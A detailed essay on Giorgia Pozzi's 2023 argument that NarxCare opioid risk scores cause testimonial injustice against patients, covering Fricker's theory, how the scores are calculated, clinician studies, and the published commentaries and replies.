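# Giorgia Pozzi's "Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning" (2023): the argument, the replies and the evidence

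## Testimonial injustice and opioid risk scores before 2023

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Giorgia Pozzi (2023) argued that automated opioid risk scores in the United States lead clinicians to discount what patients tell them, and that this wrongs the patients as knowers. Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, published the paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. It applies the concept of testimonial injustice, which was developed to describe prejudice between people, to the output of software. Other ethicists discussed this step in commentaries, and Pozzi (2023) defended it later that year in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*.

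### Fricker's account

The concept of testimonial injustice comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). An epistemic injustice wrongs someone in their capacity as a knower. The book's first chapter, "Testimonial Injustice", starts from the ordinary situation of a listener deciding how far to believe a speaker. The listener has a duty to match the credibility they give the speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who is given less credibility than the evidence supports suffers a credibility deficit.

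Listeners make these judgements quickly and rely on stereotypes. Fricker thinks this can be reasonable, since some stereotypes are reliable, but she objects when a stereotype contains a prejudice against the speaker's social identity, such as their race, gender or class. She defines the central case of testimonial injustice as an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit". Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who stands trial for rape in Alabama in 1935. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with the left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely disbelieve him, so a listener can commit a testimonial injustice without malice and without noticing.

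Fricker calls Robinson's case systematic because racial prejudice affects him in work, law and every other part of life. Journal referees who dogmatically dislike a research method can also commit a testimonial injustice against an author, but it is incidental because their prejudice does not expose the author to other kinds of injustice.

Fricker does not count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice. She imagines a philosopher who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in ethics, the philosopher gives his opinion little weight. He is in fact an ethicist employed in a medical department, so he has suffered a credibility deficit but, in Fricker's view, no testimonial injustice. She says the same even if the philosopher's search was hopelessly careless. The philosopher is then to blame for a stupid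 error, but nothing ethically bad entered her judgement of him. Fricker concedes that this is largely a point about terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.

The restriction to prejudice matters when a risk score influences whether a doctor believes a patient. On Fricker's account, a doctor who disbelieves a patient only because of a clerical error in a database has made a mistake, but not committed a testimonial injustice. Anyone who argues that the use of a risk score involves testimonial injustice therefore has to identify a prejudice, perhaps in the doctor's view of people who take opioids or in the way the developers built the score.

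Pozzi's argument also relies on the idea of a marker of trustworthiness, a sign a listener uses to decide how far to believe a speaker. Pozzi takes the idea from Fricker, along with the example of being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. People were more inclined to believe a man who had that status and to doubt a woman because she lacked it, though it had no bearing on whether either was telling the truth.

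### Illness and pain

Philosophers applied Fricker's account to medicine well before anyone applied it to risk scores. In *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014), Carel and Kidd argued that ill people are especially vulnerable to testimonial injustice because others presume them to be cognitively unreliable or emotionally unstable, and so give their testimony less credence. They argued that ill people also face hermeneutical injustice, a disadvantage in understanding or communicating one's own experience, because shared language offers few ways to describe what illness is like. In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016), they traced both problems to negative stereotypes and to structural features of modern healthcare.

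A post on Cardiff University's *Testimonial injustice in healthcare* proposes that some patients feel disbelieved because their clinician believed them but failed to acknowledge it. Those cases would call for better communication rather than the work on biased attitudes that testimonial injustice requires.

The issue is most acute with pain. Pozzi observes that if a patient reports pain and an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor hardly needs to ask whether the patient is credible. Chronic pain often has no visible or measurable sign, so the patient's report may be the main or only evidence. The doctor then has to judge the patient's credibility, and stereotypes can influence that judgment more. Pozzi cites research in which observers underestimated women's pain, and other research that links the undertreatment of black patients to false beliefs about how much pain they can endure. Patients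 who ask for opioids also face the stigma of addiction.

### Algorithms and epistemic injustice before Pozzi

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, had already argued that predictive software can wrong people as knowers. They insist that this harm is discriminatory and differs from an unfair distribution of goods. They illustrate this with the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*, in which a teacher gives a black pupil extra help because she assumes he comes from a broken home. When he tells her he has two parents who own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." He gains materially, but she refuses to believe him about his own family.

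Symons and Alvarado's main real-life case is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused him release and cited his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. By comparing his assessment with those of other inmates, Rodriguez worked out that one survey question had probably driven his score. He could not prove it, because the company treated the weights as trade secrets. Symons and Alvarado see hermeneutical injustice in the opacity that at first kept him from understanding what had happened to him. They see a testimonial harm wherever decision-makers automatically rank a person below the software as a knower.

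Symons and Alvarado widen Fricker's account. They say that an epistemic injustice occurs when someone's credibility is wrongly reduced "in virtue of one's marginal or subordinate social position", and they think it can happen to anyone subordinate to an institution that uses such tools, including university faculty. Subordination is easier to show than the prejudice Fricker requires, so injustice is easier to establish on their account and, to some extent, on Pozzi's, which cites them.

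The closest forerunner to Pozzi's paper is McCradden, Hui and Buchman's *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on 29 December 2022. Pozzi's paper, submitted in September, appeared two weeks later. McCradden and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who needs opioids after surgery. A machine learning system built into the local prescription database predicts that she has a high risk of opioid use disorder. She explains that she has managed chronic pain from endometriosis with occasional opioids for over a decade and that nothing else works. The physician knows that colleagues use the algorithm widely, assumes that she is an unreliable narrator and declines to prescribe. McCradden and colleagues call this testimonial injustice because the physician downgraded her account solely because of the prediction.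 They recommend "epistemic humility", meaning that clinicians should keep in mind the limits of their own expertise and of the software. How closely the scenario resembles practice depends on what the real software calculates.

### How NarxCare scores are built

A prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP, is a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Pozzi's paper expands the first "P" as "Prediction", but the database makes no predictions, and it doesn't record how patients take the drugs. NarxCare, commercial software from Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), turns two years of these records into charts and scores. Clinicians and pharmacists can see the results in the software they already use for patient records.

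Each patient has three Narx Scores, one each for narcotics (chiefly opioids), sedatives and stimulants. Take a narcotic score of 452. The last digit means that the patient has two active narcotic prescriptions. The first two digits, 45, express the patient's exposure relative to other people in the home state's database. According to NarxCare's support pages, they come from four quantities:

- the number of prescribers
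- the number of pharmacies
- the total dosage (for stimulants, the number of days supplied)
- the number of days on which prescriptions overlap

The software tallies each quantity over the last two months, six months, year and two years. Recent prescriptions count for more, because one from last month falls within all four periods while one from eighteen months ago falls within only the longest.

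PMP AWARxE's *Narx Score Tutorial*, written for users of a state PDMP website, explains how the score is calculated. The developers used data from over five million patients to set a scale from 0 to 99 for every quantity and period. The first two digits of a patient's score are a weighted average of the patient's positions on these scales. Dosage has half the weight, and prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps share the other half. The third digit is the number of active prescriptions. Suppose a patient with two active prescriptions averages 60 on dosage and 30 on the rest. Then ½ × 60 + ½ × 30 = 45, and the score is 452. A patient with two active prescriptions who averages 30 on dosage and 60 on the rest also gets 452, although the first patient has taken higher doses from fewer sources. According to the support pages, different patterns can produce the same score, and clinicians should check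 the underlying records.

Over 78% of scores fall below 200, and fewer than 1% exceed 650. Scores between 200 and 500 are meant for people who receive large amounts of medication in line with guidelines, for example from a single prescriber and a single pharmacy. Someone who does everything their doctor asks can therefore have a score of 452, higher than over three quarters of the people in the database. A score of 000 can mean that data are missing.

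The Overdose Risk Score is a separate number. PMP AWARxE's *Overdose Risk Score* describes an early version that developers built from a case-control study of overdose deaths in Ohio in 2014, which compared people who died with people who did not. They evaluated more than 70 variables from the prescription database with machine learning and logistic regression, a statistical method that weights inputs to best separate two groups. They scaled the result so that the risk of overdose death doubles roughly every 100 points. A patient at 500 would have about eight times the risk of a patient at 200 (2 × 2 × 2). The scale compares patients' risks and doesn't give anyone's actual chance of dying. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* describes the score as a logistic regression on ten inputs from the PDMP and puts about 90% of patients below 400.

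Only the Overdose Risk Score is learned from outcome data, and it counts as machine learning if logistic regression does. The Narx Scores are not machine learning, because they follow a fixed formula that includes no data on overdoses or diagnoses. Pozzi says these systems predict addiction or misuse, but neither score is now described as measuring either one.

The company once encouraged that reading. In a 2019 product sheet on the website of DC Health, the health department of the District of Columbia, it equated higher Narx Scores with "higher risk and misuse" and advertised predictive scores for outcomes that include addiction. Bamboo Health's *Product Overview NarxCare* (2022) kept the heading "predictive risk scores" but mentioned only overdose death. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) described the Overdose Risk Score as indicating a "correlation", and in undated answers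 to questions the company denies that the score predicts anything about an individual. The new wording does little to settle how a busy clinician will read a number with "risk" in its name.

### The dispute over criminal justice data

Pozzi lists criminal history among the attributes used to calculate the scores, and argues that using it disadvantages racial minorities because the police watch them more closely. Sources disagree about whether NarxCare has ever used such data. The 2019 sheet from DC Health's website says that the predictive scores draw on PDMP data and on other data that "may include" medical claims, health records, ambulance data and criminal justice data. Bamboo Health now says that no component of NarxCare has ever contained criminal history, and that its analytics do not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. *About NarxCare*, a sheet for patients from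 the Florida Department of Health, also says that all the risk factors behind the scores come from PDMP data.

Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023), in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*, are not reassured. They point out that a state user manual from May 2020 said the platform could and would take in other data in future, and that several states put criminal justice histories into the PDMP itself, so a promise to use only PDMP data does not necessarily exclude those histories. Until 2021, the company belonged to Appriss, a group that also made software for law enforcement using warrants and incarceration records.

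This evidence shows that the company advertised the capability and had a sister business with the data, but not that any score in clinical use drew on a criminal record. The published accounts of both scores mention only prescription data. Pozzi's statement is therefore best read as unproven. Prescription data alone can also mislead, though this is a weaker worry. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had cancer, and so had good reason to see several prescribers.

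The company says it gives its clients the inputs and their weights, but patients are not clients and cannot open NarxCare. They can ask the state for their PDMP record and have errors in it corrected, but even a physician cannot correct the score itself, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare and Patients*. A patient whose record is accurate but whose score is misleading therefore has nothing to correct, which is close to the lack of recourse that Symons and Alvarado describe.

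### Reach and legal duties

Bamboo Health says that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare. The company runs the underlying database for more than 40 states and territories, but warns that not all of them use the scores. Buonora and colleagues report that record systems in over 45 states display the scores, and that they reach over a billion patient encounters a year. The billion figure probably overstates NarxCare's reach, because Bamboo Health (2021) used it in a press release for its whole business, which includes services unrelated to opioids. The state counts may differ because a hospital or pharmacy chain can display the scores where the state does not.

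Pozzi, relying on a 2018 article, reports that 13 states required health workers to consult the database, while Buonora and colleagues call state mandates "near-universal". The requirements vary by state, and Bamboo Health tells patients only that the law requires a check in certain clinical situations before a prescriber orders certain types of drug. According to McCradden and colleagues, some physicians risk losing their licence if they fail to consult the database.

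Each of these accounts describes a duty to check the patient's record. None describes a law that obliges a doctor to follow a score, and Bamboo Health instructs users never to treat one as the sole justification for providing or refusing medication. In practice, checking the record is harder to separate from following the score. Where a state has built NarxCare into its database, a doctor who makes the required check may see the score on the same screen. Buonora and colleagues also describe "a tenor of fear" among clinicians, who know that the federal Drug Enforcement Administration monitors PDMP data. A doctor who is legally free to believe the patient may still worry that an investigator would question a prescription written despite a high score.

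## The argument of Pozzi's January 2023 paper

### Kathryn's case

Pozzi begins with the case of a woman called Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while her health was still precarious. She was told that she probably didn't know "how high some risk scores are in your chart". The scores came from NarxCare. Pozzi takes the facts from the journalist Maia Szalavitz's 2021 article in *Wired*.

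*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi 2023), a companion paper that appeared eleven days later, gives more details of Kathryn's case. Kathryn has endometriosis, which causes her severe abdominal pain, and oral opioids mostly kept the pain under control. The hospital gave her opioids at first, then dismissed her a couple of days later. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her because of the score, and pharmacies refused to serve her. Kathryn eventually worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had probably raised her score, but she found no way to clear her record.

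Pozzi thinks Kathryn was wronged in two ways, by losing treatment and by losing her standing as someone who knows about her own body. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs, but she could not get anyone to act on that knowledge. Even if another hospital had given her the same medication the next day, the first hospital would still have wronged her as a knower.

The case shows that clinicians can cite a score when they turn a patient away, and that a patient's innocent explanation may not be accepted. A single report cannot show how often this happens, and this one leaves the clinicians' reasoning uncertain. They may have disbelieved Kathryn, or believed her and still feared an overdose or an investigation, and only disbelief would be a credibility deficit. The case also does not isolate the effect of the software. If the pets' medicines were on Kathryn's record, a doctor reading a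 plain list of prescriptions would have seen them too. But the list might have helped her, because a doctor could have noticed a vet among the prescribers, which a three-digit score does not show.

### The argument in five steps

Pozzi sets out the argument in continuous prose. Reconstructed as steps, it runs as follows:

1. When a patient's pain has no visible or measurable cause, the doctor has to judge how far to believe the patient, and relies on markers of trustworthiness to do so.
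2. Clinicians treat PDMP risk scores as markers of trustworthiness, and so give less credibility to patients with high scores.
3. This is epistemically unjustified, because a score is a poor basis for judging an individual patient's credibility.
4. It is also morally unjustified, because it burdens people who are already disadvantaged and shuts patients out of decisions about their care.
5. Patients whom clinicians disbelieve because of their scores therefore suffer testimonial injustice.

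Pozzi sometimes states the conclusion as a conditional, saying that if clinicians discredit patients because they treat the scores as markers of trustworthiness, the result is a form of testimonial injustice. This conditional could be true even if clinicians seldom behave this way. But Pozzi also claims that clinicians do behave this way, which philosophical argument alone cannot establish. In a footnote, Pozzi concedes that the scores' influence varies from state to state and that relying on them may not yet be the predominant practice.

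Pozzi allows that a doctor with valid reasons to distrust a patient may disregard what the patient says without wronging them. For example, if a patient says that nobody else has prescribed her opioids, but the database lists another doctor's prescription from the week before, the doctor has a reason to doubt that statement. A high score on its own does not contradict anything the patient has said. Pozzi's argument therefore depends on showing that a high score is not a valid reason for disbelief.

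The wording of Pozzi's qualification also widens Fricker's concept. Pozzi writes that testimonial injustice occurs when the reasons for disregarding testimony are epistemically invalid, "such as in a case of unfounded prejudice". Here prejudice is only one example of an invalid reason, whereas for Fricker there is no testimonial injustice without it.

### Why a score is a poor guide to credibility

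Pozzi objects that outsiders cannot check how the software arrives at a score. The evidence comes from J. Oliva's 2022 *California Law Review* article, *Dosing Discrimination*, which describes NarxCare's models as protected by trade secrecy. A doctor who does not know why a score is high cannot tell whether the cause is related to misuse.

Pozzi combines this complaint about secrecy with one about complexity. In the companion paper, Pozzi describes machine learning algorithms that revise their own rules as new data come in and grow too complicated for anyone to follow. This description fits NarxCare badly, since a person with the weights could work out either kind of score by hand. Secrecy is the more serious problem, especially for patients, since the company says it gives the weights to its clients. The argument may not need the point about opacity. *How much credibility does my testimony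 deserve?*, Pozzi's short summary for the journal's blog, omits it and gives three other reasons against relying on the scores: automation bias, misclassification and the scale of the harm.

Misclassification is connected to what philosophers call the reference class problem. A reference class is a group of people who share an attribute, such as having consulted a certain number of doctors. If an outcome is more common in that group, a statistical system estimates a higher risk for each member. But everyone belongs to many groups. A woman may belong both to the class of people with five prescribers and to the much smaller class of people whose illness requires five specialists. Her risk may look high in the first group and ordinary in the second, and her doctor cannot tell from the figures alone which group to go by.

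Pozzi concludes that it is not legitimate to move from the population to the individual "without further consideration". Without that qualification, the claim would rule out much of medicine, because doctors routinely apply group statistics to individuals, for example when they prescribe a drug because it helped most people in a trial. The objection therefore applies to a doctor who looks at the score and asks nothing further, but not to one who uses the score to start a conversation, as Pozzi acknowledges doctors ideally should.

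Pozzi concentrates on whether the scores reflect a patient's real drug use, but even a perfectly accurate overdose score would not measure the patient's honesty. A patient can face a high risk of overdose because her doctor prescribed high doses, and still describe her pain truthfully. A score that reliably detected misuse would have some bearing on honesty, since people who misuse drugs may have reasons to hide it, but the company behind NarxCare does not now claim that either score does this. This objection seems stronger than the one about opacity, because it would still apply if the company published every weight.

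### Disadvantaged groups and the right to be heard

Pozzi's moral case starts with the proxies, the measurable attributes that stand in for the risk developers want to estimate. *Dosing Discrimination* lists criminal history, sexual trauma, the number of prescribers, the method of payment and the distance travelled for treatment. In the companion paper, Pozzi explains how these can penalise people for innocent facts. People in rural areas travel further to a pharmacy, and people with serious illnesses see more doctors. Women are more likely than men to report sexual abuse and seek psychological support, so counting trauma as a risk factor raises their scores.

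Some of these people already struggle to get doctors to believe their reports of pain. A high score lowers their credibility further, which makes it harder for them to persuade anyone that the score is wrong.

The evidence that NarxCare uses the proxies listed in this argument is uneven. It is disputed whether NarxCare has ever used criminal records, and the company denies using payment method. Published accounts of the scores mention only prescription data, which would not include a history of trauma. Both sides agree that NarxCare uses the number of prescribers. The argument is therefore better supported for people with complicated illnesses than for women or racial minorities, at least where it depends on these proxies.

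Pozzi's other moral ground is the right to convey information. Following the philosopher Lani Watson, Pozzi holds that doctors have duties to seek, receive and impart information, and that patients have corresponding rights to learn their test results in terms they understand, to tell the doctor about their own condition, and to have the doctor take what they say into account. When a doctor decides by the score, the patient only receives the decision. Pozzi calls this a return to paternalism, but an odd one, because the doctor also loses authority to the software.

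Pozzi also cites reports of patients who did not know that software had played a part in the refusal. A patient who does not know about her score cannot dispute it. She also has no reason to mention, say, the medicines for her pets, so the doctor never hears the explanation that might have changed the decision.

### From a prejudiced listener to an institution

Pozzi argues that the injustice becomes structural, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's article *Epistemic justice as a virtue of social institutions* (2012). In the passage Pozzi quotes, Anderson calls the exclusion of testimony structural if an institution's design shuts people out "without anyone having to decide to do so". On this account, certain patients could go unheard in a health system even if no doctor wished to silence them.

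Pozzi contrasts this with bias in a single doctor. If a doctor refuses pain relief because the patient is a woman, an unbiased colleague involved in her care can, in principle, notice and correct the decision. With a risk score, the next doctor and the pharmacist may see the same number, so their opinions are no longer independent of the first doctor's. Citing Symons and Alvarado, Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum", in which patients have no recourse against an inaccurate score and the harm spreads on a large scale.

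Pozzi goes further and says that individual doctors do not have the power to look beyond the score. This is too strong, since doctors may lawfully prescribe to a patient with a high score. The companion paper accepts that they formally have the last word, but adds that they prescribe to such patients at their own risk, because the authorities may label them overprescribers and they could lose their licences. The structural claim is more convincing as a claim about pressure, because doctors take a personal risk if they believe the patient and prescribe, but little risk if they refuse.

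This differs considerably from Fricker's central case, in which the jurors disbelieve Tom Robinson because of their racial prejudice. A jury without that prejudice would have heard him fairly, so Fricker looks to virtuous listeners, who learn to notice and correct for their prejudices. In the situation Pozzi describes, replacing a prejudiced doctor with a fair-minded one might still leave the patient without treatment. According to the companion paper, virtuous listening is not enough when doctors themselves depend on the system.

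The structural account explains how patients can suffer without anyone intending it, but it makes the label "testimonial injustice" harder to justify. Pozzi gives Fricker's definition, on which the listener's prejudice causes the loss of credibility. If a fair-minded doctor defers to the score, the prejudice has to be somewhere else, perhaps in the choice of proxies or in the stigma attached to people who take opioids. Pozzi mentions both but does not explain whether either would satisfy the definition. Fricker does recognise a purely structural injustice with no perpetrator, but she classes it as hermeneutical injustice.

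### Do clinicians treat the scores as markers of trustworthiness?

Pozzi's evidence that clinicians use the scores this way comes mainly from three studies by overlapping groups of researchers. In all three, clinicians described their own practice.

In the earliest study, Hildebran and colleagues (2014) held two online focus groups and seven telephone interviews with 35 clinicians from nine states, in fields including pain management, emergency medicine, psychiatry and dentistry. Some, mainly in pain clinics, checked the PDMP for every patient at every visit. Others checked only for new patients, for new opioid prescriptions or when they suspected abuse. Some openly discussed what they found with the patient, some avoided the subject and some were confrontational. One clinician described leaving the room to fetch the PDMP report and then confronting patients "if it seems like they're lying".

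Hildebran and colleagues (2016) used further interviews to study how clinicians talk to patients when the PDMP database contains something worrying. One clinician called it "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the PDMP secret as far as possible. Leichtling and colleagues (2017) studied how clinicians used the database in their decisions. Participants said that when a new patient had a worrying profile, they declined to prescribe unless they could verify that the patient had an acute condition.

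The finding by Leichtling and colleagues supports the first step of the argument well. Clinicians were more willing to prescribe when they could verify the condition, which suggests that the patient's credibility matters most when they cannot. The finding gives less support to the claim that database information overrides testimony, because it concerns new patients, whom clinicians hardly know, and because a clinician can decline to prescribe without disbelieving the patient. Pozzi also reads the studies by Hildebran and colleagues selectively. Some clinicians in those studies cut off conversation, but others in the 2014 study talked openly about addiction and safety.

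A more basic problem is that none of the findings Pozzi cites mentions an algorithmic score. The clinicians speak of PDMP "profiles" and "reports". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Prescription drug monitoring programs* (2018) describes the standard profile of the period as something like a spreadsheet of prescriptions. By May 2017 roughly half the states had added summaries, risk assessments or graphics, so some participants in the later studies may have seen more than a list. The clinicians in the 2014 study cannot have seen the Overdose Risk Score, because its developers built it from data on deaths in 2014.

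A list and a score provide different kinds of evidence. If a patient denies having another prescriber but the list shows one, the doctor may have the valid reason for disbelief that Pozzi's qualification allows. The doctor can also use the list to ask about a particular prescription. The clinician who confronted patients was apparently comparing their answers with a report, which is different from trusting a prediction.

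The three studies therefore support a claim about prescription databases more than one about machine learning. They suggest that clinicians weigh the database against what patients tell them, and that some do this without giving the patient much chance to reply. If a plain list can produce this behaviour, any injustice does not depend on machine learning, and removing the scores would not end it. Other evidence in Pozzi's two papers has the same limitation. A systematic review by Picco and colleagues (2021), which Pozzi cites for a rise in refusals and discharges, concerns PDMPs in general, and a study of patients' experiences by Haines and colleagues (2022) draws on an Australian helpline.

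Scores could still make matters worse. In discussions reported by the Pew Charitable Trusts, some participants worried that condensed information might discourage prescribers from examining the full profile. A doctor who reads only the summary would miss any details that might support the patient's account.

*Physician Responses to Enhanced Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Profiles* (2019) comes closer to testing this. The researchers interviewed 93 physicians at three national medical conferences. Each physician read one of three invented patient histories and saw a standard profile and an enhanced one, with features such as summaries or graphics. The physicians thought the enhanced profiles could save time and make information easier to understand, but the researchers found little indication that the profiles would change prescribing decisions. Physicians asked for evidence that the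 risk scores had been validated, and warned against any suggestion that a risk warning should override clinical judgement.

These answers count against the idea that doctors simply defer to a score, but they are weak evidence about ordinary practice because the patients were imaginary and the physicians had no one else waiting to be seen. The physicians also worried about their liability if they prescribed when the enhanced profile indicated risk. This worry supports Pozzi's point about pressure, since a doctor can doubt a score and still be afraid to go against it.

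### Hermeneutical injustice and the question of remedies

In the companion paper, Pozzi argues that the same software also causes hermeneutical injustice. She sets three conditions for this: the system has an unwarranted power to establish meanings, this hinders understanding and communication between doctors and patients, and marginalised groups suffer as a result. The meaning at issue is that of addiction, which medicine already defines. In Pozzi's view, the software applies its own definition through its choice of proxies and thresholds, and neither patients nor doctors can correct it. She calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation", and counts doctors among its victims because they bear responsibility for decisions they cannot fully influence. On this account, Kathryn could not make sense of what was happening to her when the hospital sent her home. The argument is vulnerable on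 the facts, because neither NarxCare score is now presented as a measure of addiction. Pozzi would need to show that clinicians read the scores as if they were, which is again a claim about clinicians' behaviour.

In the paper on testimonial injustice, Pozzi concludes that using machine learning to identify patients at risk of drug abuse is neither epistemically nor morally legitimate, and that handing such delicate decisions to software will not ease the opioid crisis. The claim about the crisis goes beyond the argument, which concerns credibility and includes no evidence on overdoses or addiction. Pozzi says the paper does not offer possible solutions, but presents a clearer understanding of the problem as a step towards machine learning systems that are both epistemically and ethically just. This hope for better systems suggests that developers and health services could reform the risk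 scores, but it is not obvious how that fits with Pozzi's verdict, which seems to require abandoning them.

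## The 2023 commentaries and Pozzi's reply

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published Pozzi's paper online on 12 January 2023 and printed it in the August issue with five commentaries and a reply, each two pages long. Beside the paper, the journal printed a link to one of the commentaries, Tina Nguyen's *PDMP causes more than just testimonial injustice* (2023). Pozzi's reply answers two objections, one from Nguyen and one from psychiatry, and does not discuss the other three commentaries.

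### Prejudice with and without software

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning: a perspective from psychiatry*, George Gillett (2023) extends Pozzi's worries about PDMPs to traditional clinical practice. In the paper's abstract, Gillett questions whether inaccurate clinicians are necessarily preferable to inaccurate machine learning models. Pozzi quotes Gillett as saying that traditional psychiatric practice is "far from a utopia, free from epistemic injustice" and that Pozzi's argument risks portraying it as one.

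There is plenty of support for this in psychiatry, where patients' testimony can be discounted without any software being involved. McCradden and colleagues point out that stereotypes of people with mental illness often encourage clinicians to treat their testimony as irrelevant, confused or time-consuming.

Pozzi replies that nobody disputes the point, and that testimonial injustice is common between people in ordinary care. The earlier texts support this. In the January paper, Pozzi wrote that human judgements of credibility can be "just as biased", and made a similar concession on the journal's blog four days later, well before Gillett's commentary appeared. The charge of idealisation better fits the passage in which unbiased colleagues notice and correct a prejudiced doctor's decision. That passage assumes that such colleagues see the patient and do not share the prejudice. Pozzi also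 accepts Fricker's view that prejudices are entrenched in society and hard to detect, which makes such correction less likely.

Pozzi rejects the idea that the two kinds of injustice are equivalent, for two reasons. One is that many doctors see the same misleading score, a point about scale already made in the January paper.

Scale can matter even if doctors and software make mistakes equally often. Suppose each doctor wrongly disbelieves one patient in five, independently of the others. The chance that three doctors will all disbelieve the same patient is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If all three instead follow the same score, and it is wrong about one patient in five, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times as high, although each doctor is right as often as before. Even a score that was wrong about only one patient in twenty would leave more patients disbelieved by all three doctors (5%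 against 0.8%), while reducing individual misjudgements by three quarters.

These invented figures favour Pozzi's argument because they are based on the assumption that doctors make mistakes independently. If most doctors share a prejudice about women in pain, their mistakes coincide too, and the difference shrinks. The strength of the point about scale therefore depends on how much doctors' errors already coincide and how accurate the score is compared with the human judgement it would replace. Pozzi gives no figures for either.

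Pozzi's other reason is that current use of PDMPs does not seem to give doctors what they need when a score and a patient disagree. To avoid dismissing the patient too early, a doctor needs evidence that does not come from the software and must be able to use it to justify a decision against the score. The claim about evidence is doubtful, since a doctor can still examine the patient, ask about her history, call an earlier prescriber or read the prescriptions behind the score. Such evidence is often thin in chronic pain, but it would be equally thin without the software. The claim about justification is stronger, because a doctor who trusts the patient may now have to defend that trust against the score.

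Funer and Salloch (2023), in *‘Can I trust my patient?’*, note that physicians have to base treatment on predictions of how patients will behave, even though these may be wrong, and that developers are now building machine learning tools to improve them. This complicates Pozzi's argument, because predicting what someone will do differs from judging whether they are telling the truth. A patient who promises to take her tablets as prescribed may be sincere and still be mistaken about what she will do in six months, so her doctor can doubt the prediction without thinking that she is lying. Kathryn, however, was reporting her past when she said that she had never misused drugs, and she knew more about it than anyone else. The charge of testimonial injustice is more persuasive for reports like hers, and for reports of pain, than for promises about the future.

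Gillett also suggests that machine learning could help patients, for example by helping them understand their own psychiatric condition. Pozzi agrees that this could be beneficial but considers it a very different use of the technology. Pozzi objects to quick technical fixes for deep social problems such as the opioid crisis, and says this is not a general case against machine learning in medicine. Both agree that developers should explicitly design medical systems for epistemic justice. On Pozzi's answer, the injustice depends on what doctors do with the software's output. They can consult a risk score instead of a patient's account, whereas a patient who understands her condition better has more to tell them.

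### Automation bias and mixed-up records

Nguyen argues in the abstract of the commentary that Pozzi "mentions but ultimately glosses over" automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. According to Nguyen, the physicians Pozzi describes show this bias when they trust a score over the patient's own account. The criticism is partly fair. In the January paper, Pozzi gives automation bias as the first reason clinicians should not treat scores as markers of trustworthiness, but discusses it in only a couple of sentences and a footnote.

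There is some testimony that prescribers do overrate the warnings from these databases. In *Ghosts in the script-monitoring machine*, a Medical Republic article about Australian monitoring systems, a Professor Nielsen says that some prescribers see a red flag and conclude that they cannot prescribe, which Nielsen calls a misinterpretation of what the states intended. This is one expert's observation, and it doesn't show how many prescribers react this way.

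Nguyen also argues that a technical problem with PDMPs can lead to physical harm. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* (Nguyen, 2024), an editorial that cites the commentary, calls the problem "overlay". An electronic health record wrongly pulls in data from other patients with similar demographics and combines everything in one chart. The patient then gets an incorrect risk score, and someone in chronic pain may not receive the medication they need. Nguyen adds that patients may come to mistrust their doctors and avoid seeking care.

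A score calculated from prescription data would go wrong in the same way if the database added one person's prescriptions to another person's record. For example, a woman with one doctor and one pharmacy might have a stranger's prescriptions, from three other doctors and two other pharmacies, added to her record. She would then appear to have four doctors and three pharmacies. Her total recorded dosage would rise, and her prescriptions would seem to overlap because she and the stranger were taking medicines at the same time. All four quantities behind a Narx Score would increase, and she would look like someone who goes from doctor to doctor for drugs.

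In overlay, the record itself is false, whereas the biased or secret formulas that Pozzi emphasises can mislead a doctor even when the record is accurate. Publishing the formula would not help, and reading the full list of prescriptions might make matters worse, because the list would appear to contradict what the patient says. Patients can ask the state to correct errors in their records, though. Fricker does not count innocent errors of this kind as testimonial injustice, so Nguyen's example better supports the claim that PDMPs can hurt patients than Pozzi's claim that the wrong is testimonial injustice.

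Pozzi accepts that the physical harm deserves attention and says that Kathryn's case already shows it. The paper concentrated on epistemic harm because people tend to overlook it.

### Whether doctors have to follow the score

Pozzi agrees that automation bias is important but denies that it explains everything. Automation bias is an attitude, and the training Nguyen recommends can correct it. But Pozzi argues that even a doctor with a critical attitude would find it extremely hard to go against a score, because doctors are "legally required to observe PDMP recommendations".

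If "observe" means "obey", this is a stronger duty than the one in published accounts of the mandates, which is to check the record, and stronger than the one in Pozzi's January paper, which is to "consult" it. The reply cites *Dosing Discrimination* for the legal requirement. In the passage Pozzi quoted from that article in January, Oliva argues that mandates and surveillance by law enforcement lead clinicians to rely increasingly on the scores. That claim is about how doctors respond to the law, and is consistent with their being legally free to disagree with a score.

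If "observe" only means "look at", the statement is closer to the truth in states with a mandate, although a Narx Score is a number, not a recommendation. But a duty to look at the score does not explain why a critical doctor could not disregard it.

Buonora and colleagues describe a fear of enforcement among clinicians, which supports a weaker version of the claim, that prescribing against a score is lawful but risky. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that law enforcement officials have used these platforms alongside health agencies and care providers. This fear is enough to answer Nguyen on the narrow point, because a doctor with no automation bias could still have a reason to refuse to prescribe.

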